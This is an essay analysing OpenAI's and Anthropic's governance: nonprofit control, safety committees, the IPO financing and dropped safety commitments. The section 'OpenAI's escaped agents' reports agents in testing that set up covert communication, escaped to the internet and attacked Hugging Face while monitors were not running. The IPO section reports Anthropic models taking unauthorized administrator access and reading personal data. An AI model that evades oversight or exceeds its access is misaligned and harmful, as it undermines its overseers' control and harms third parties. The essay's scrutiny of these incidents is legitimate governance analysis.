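The episode is weaker evidence about safety than its reputation suggests. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The board failed to replace a chief executive, but that doesn't show whether it could have stopped the release of a dangerous model. Employees who rallied behind a popular boss might not have supported releasing a model that frightened them. The directors also told staff very little about their reasons, and a board with a better prepared case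 might have kept more of the staff on its side.

Both current designs are vulnerable to researchers leaving in protest if the board dismisses the chief executive. Anthropic's researchers would be as hard to replace as OpenAI's, so Trust-elected directors would have to consider that they might leave before voting to dismiss Dario Amodei.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's need for capital put its structure under pressure in 2024 and 2025. Investors wanted a more conventional company and made some of their funding conditional on the change. SoftBank agreed in spring 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

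In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company, although the nonprofit's board had the formal power to refuse such a change. OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025 under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The May announcement left most of the terms open. That same month, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the two attorneys general that OpenAI had not explained what "control" meant. According to press reports, the company had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss its directors.

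The campaign also argued that the power to dismiss directors would not be enough. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for choosing profit, the replacement would face the same facts and balancing duty, and might have to make the same choice.

The letter listed six safeguards in the old structure. Setting them beside the final terms gives a rough measure of what the negotiation achieved.

| Safeguard | Old structure | OpenAI's plan in May 2025 | Terms of October 2025 |
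|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | In every decision | Not by default | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Leaders owe the mission a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | Not by default | Yes for the Foundation's directors |
| A cap on investors' profits, with the rest going to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| A majority of independent directors | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
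| Artificial general intelligence belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default | No separate right |
| The promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it | Yes | Unknown | Among the company's principles, but not in its certificate of incorporation |

OpenAI dropped the profit cap and the nonprofit's claim to artificial general intelligence. It said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". If OpenAI comes to dominate, investors will keep profits that would have gone to the nonprofit under the cap, although the Foundation would recover some of that money through its shares and warrant.

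Between May and October, the attorneys general improved the deal by securing the rule on safety decisions and a written guarantee of the safety committee's existing power over releases. In its September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in all, but still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public.

Two public officials deserve most of the credit for preserving nonprofit control. The nonprofit's directors had been prepared to give up control of the company, and they changed their minds only after the officials objected. The directors may have believed that a richer charity would do more good than a controlling one. The campaign's May letter praised them for responding to outside concerns.

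### OpenAI's escaped agents

In the first serious safety failure under OpenAI's new structure, AI agents that the company meant to keep apart in its test environment found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain assembled most of this timeline from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Exchanged messages on an improvised internal message board | A team noticed but did not understand the significance |
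| 27 June | Continued the suspicious activity | Staff linked it to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4 July | Crashed an internal server | Repaired the server, which also erased the message board |
| 7 July | Found another way to communicate at around this time | Resumed its cyberattack tests |
| July | About 700 agents took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, with more than 17,000 separate actions | Took a week to realize that its models were responsible |
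| 21 July | | Disclosed the attack |
| 18 August | | Announced new safeguards and slower training |
| 28 August | | Restarted its largest training run |

Commercial pressure may not explain these choices, since tired or overconfident staff could have made the same ones. But almost every decision before the attack allowed work on valuable models to continue. OpenAI also acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

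The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases would not have helped, because the damage happened during training and testing and OpenAI had not released these agents. The committee could have used its broader authority over safety practices, for example by requiring monitors on every test, but only if it knew that some tests ran without them.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the attack. The campaign Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the capacity to do this, because its members are part-time directors and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations.

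### Two delays and a pause

The best evidence that the committee can restrain OpenAI is testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company.

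This is a stronger record than most corporate safety committees have. It shows that the committee reviews models before release and that management has waited for it. However, the public details do not include when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what worried the committee. The committee has had authority to delay launches since September 2024, so both requests may have come before the October 2025 recapitalization. Management agreed readily, perhaps because the company respects the committee, or perhaps because the committee asked only for delays that would do little harm to the business.

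According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then stopped work on a larger scale, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. An eleven-day pause leaves expensive computers partly idle and gives competitors time to catch up, so this is evidence that OpenAI will accept a commercial disadvantage for safety.

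The pause is evidence about the Foundation only if the committee ordered it, asked for it or made management expect such an order. Paul Christiano had joined the committee eleven days before the pause began, but the timing alone does not establish that he or the committee played any part in it. Management could have made the same decision under an investor-elected board, because another escape would have brought lawsuits and angry customers. Minutes or a dated resolution from the committee would settle who decided, and OpenAI Group's mission report would be a natural place to publish that information.

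### Critics' verdicts after a year

*OpenAI Report Card* credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but "not the intent". It is harsher on safety, accusing the company of dismantling four safety teams over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Preparedness closed shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

The first two teams closed in 2024, so their closures are evidence about OpenAI's general direction rather than the Foundation's first year in its present role. A company can also close a team and continue its work elsewhere. The critics say it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, which suggests they had largely made up their minds about the structure before they graded it.

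Not For Private Gain's September assessment is more mixed, and its most useful criticism concerns OpenAI's two safety policies. The older Preparedness Framework applies to models the company uses internally and requires it to stop development when a model reaches a critical level of danger. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and Europe, mostly covers models released outside the company. California's penalties apply to the newer framework, whose promises are weaker. The Hugging Face attack came from models under internal testing, which the newer framework covers least.

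The campaign also objects that OpenAI was writing its safeguards for Astra, the model it was then training, only after finding that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. The Preparedness Framework said the company would update the policy before any model reached that level.

OpenAI has replied partly through its actions. On 18 August it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, and it called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". It appointed Christiano, which answered the campaign's complaint that the Foundation still lacked a second director of its own. It also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, supporting stronger safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. *OpenAI Report Card* counters that the company's own reforms remain voluntary. OpenAI's support for binding rules still deserves some weight because the company would have to obey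 them, though so would its competitors.

### Anthropic's investors and their conditions

Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, but their Class N stock gives them no general vote. The company's main suppliers are in a similar position. Their influence comes from contracts, which Rijo and Zinner describe using the IPO filings.

| Partner | Money | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
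| Google | Up to $30 billion in funding; bought about $10 billion of stock at the IPO | Can tie the funding to revenue targets |
| Amazon | Earlier investments, including notes that became shares at the IPO | Some money depends on milestones; a 12% cap on its stake |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion, of which it paid $2.5 billion at the IPO | Pays as Anthropic receives and installs its chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes to cover chip rent; about $1 billion of stock | Charges 9% interest, or 13% during a "Breach Period" |

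Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of outstanding stock after the offering, which appears inconsistent with its 12% cap. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting shares.

The revenue targets tied to Google's funding of Anthropic are the clearest example of how money could influence a safety decision. If Anthropic were close to a target when its safety staff asked for another month to test a model, the delay would cost a month of sales and might also postpone billions of dollars in funding. Anthropic's executives would know this, so the targets could influence their decision even if Google never voted, complained or knew about the model. The targets are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how often this situation is likely to arise.

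Broadcom's notes also put pressure on Anthropic, but more slowly. Unpaid interest compounds quarterly, so $1 billion of debt grows to about $1.09 billion in a year at the normal rate and about $1.14 billion at the higher one. Anthropic's revenue needs to grow faster than the debt for the arrangement to pay off.

The Trust has no known power to approve or reject contracts like these. The directors it elects could vote against one that came before the board, but once Anthropic has signed, replacing directors would not cancel the debt.

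Zinner sensibly points out that a supplier's having contractual rights does not show that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. The share sale also relaxed some of the conditions. Google and AMD together paid $12.5 billion in cash that Anthropic would otherwise have had to qualify for later, so that much less of the contracts' money is now conditional.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

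In February 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic risked its government business by refusing to lift its bans on using them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

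Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that some customers may delay or cancel purchases.

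This episode is the best evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, but it is much weaker evidence that the Trust works. Anthropic's executives chose to refuse, whereas the Trust exists for cases in which executives want money that conflicts with the mission. The trustees may have encouraged the refusal, but the outcome would look the same if they had only heard about it afterward. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win customers who shared its concerns.

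OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract. This matters because a military contract could count as a safety decision, in which case OpenAI Group's directors would have had to ignore the revenue.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic also dropped a safety commitment in February 2026, according to TIME. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it not to train more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Anthropic argued that stopping on its own would do little good if less careful developers carried on.

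Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow development of the most advanced models alone and thinks the whole industry would have to act together. The argument is reasonable, since a company that stops training may lose its influence over the rest of the industry. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise, and a commitment to stop matters most when competition makes it hard to keep.

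The trustees had a formal role here, because Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the Trust. They could object but not veto a change, so even unanimous opposition from them would not have been enough to keep the promise.

Anthropic made its most expensive stand and one of its most criticized retreats in the same month. Trust-elected directors held at most half of the occupied board seats at the time and became a majority only in April, so neither decision shows how a board with a Trust-elected majority behaves.

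### The November 2026 share sale

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its initial range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The public offering raised $93.5 billion after its underwriters used their option to buy extra shares. About $2 billion of that went to existing stockholders who sold shares. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of its Class N stock at the same price to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

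Anthropic needs the money mainly for computing power. Published totals for its commitments vary because reporters counted different obligations and used different versions of the filing:

- Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.
- Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives $750 billion in computing commitments.
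- Zinner, who used the final prospectus, gives roughly $900 billion for all commitments, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The bills due within a year are slightly larger than that annual figure, and the full $900 billion is more than thirteen times as large. Some contracts require minimum payments even if customers use the models less than expected, and missing one obligation could put Anthropic in default on others.

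In the short term, though, the share sale makes caution more affordable. The new money alone would cover about 20 months of commitments at the coming year's rate. If Anthropic held back a model for three months and lost a tenth of its revenue, the delay would cost less than $2 billion. Its directors could not honestly claim that it would bankrupt the company. The pressure would come from the share price, the revenue targets and the need to grow enough to meet the later commitments.

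Anthropic is partly open about the conflict between profit and safety. It tells buyers about its balancing duty on the cover of its prospectus. It also acknowledges in the filing that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz includes a section on how Anthropic does not fully maximize profits, but thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A general warning that profits may suffer is easy for Anthropic to make, since it does not commit the company to giving up any particular sale.

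The filing also disclosed that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of its kind, but Anthropic's trustees and the safety and risk committee should also be able to explain when they learned of the access and what they asked management to change.

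Investors bought the shares despite these warnings, and the price closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading. This suggests that a company can raise large sums without letting investors choose its board. It does not show that investors expect the Trust to protect the mission, because they may have concluded that the trustees will seldom interfere.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She asks whether competition, including from Chinese models that refuse fewer requests, will lead both companies to rethink some of their restrictions.

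### What a quiet record can mean

It is unclear whether Anthropic's trustees have ever publicly opposed management or removed a director. Their documented acts are mostly appointments of directors and fellow trustees. They also wrote the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). In its foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Appointments can serve as a check, but showing that they have would require evidence that a decision came out differently because of the trustees.

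A lack of visible conflict between the trustees and management has at least three possible explanations. They may agree, which is likely to some extent because Anthropic chose the first trustees and recruited many of its staff for their interest in safety. The trustees may also have changed decisions privately. An executive who expects an objection may drop a plan before anyone writes it down, and a well-run company would settle most disputes this way. Or the trustees may be too weak or poorly informed to object, so management would have no reason to fight them. All three explanations could also apply to the Foundation.

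Better records could help distinguish these explanations. If the trustees agreed with a decision, they could publish their reasons before its results were known. Private influence would leave traces, such as a delayed launch or a test that management added at the trustees' request. Weakness would be the most plausible explanation if the company repeatedly broke its own commitments and the trustees kept reelecting the directors responsible.

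The comparison is also lopsided because OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board faced an open conflict and lost, while the Foundation in its present form and the Trust may not have faced one. The 2023 conflict does not prove that OpenAI's current design fails, since the Foundation now has a safety committee with a contractual right to halt releases. The absence of a similar crisis at Anthropic should not count in its favor either, because a board can avoid such a crisis by never dismissing its chief executive.

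Outsiders also know more about OpenAI than about Anthropic, partly by accident. Kolter described the two delayed models because he was a witness in a lawsuit. Anthropic's trustees could have had as much influence over releases as his committee, or none. Without similar testimony or fuller reports from the Trust, the public record could look much the same in either case.
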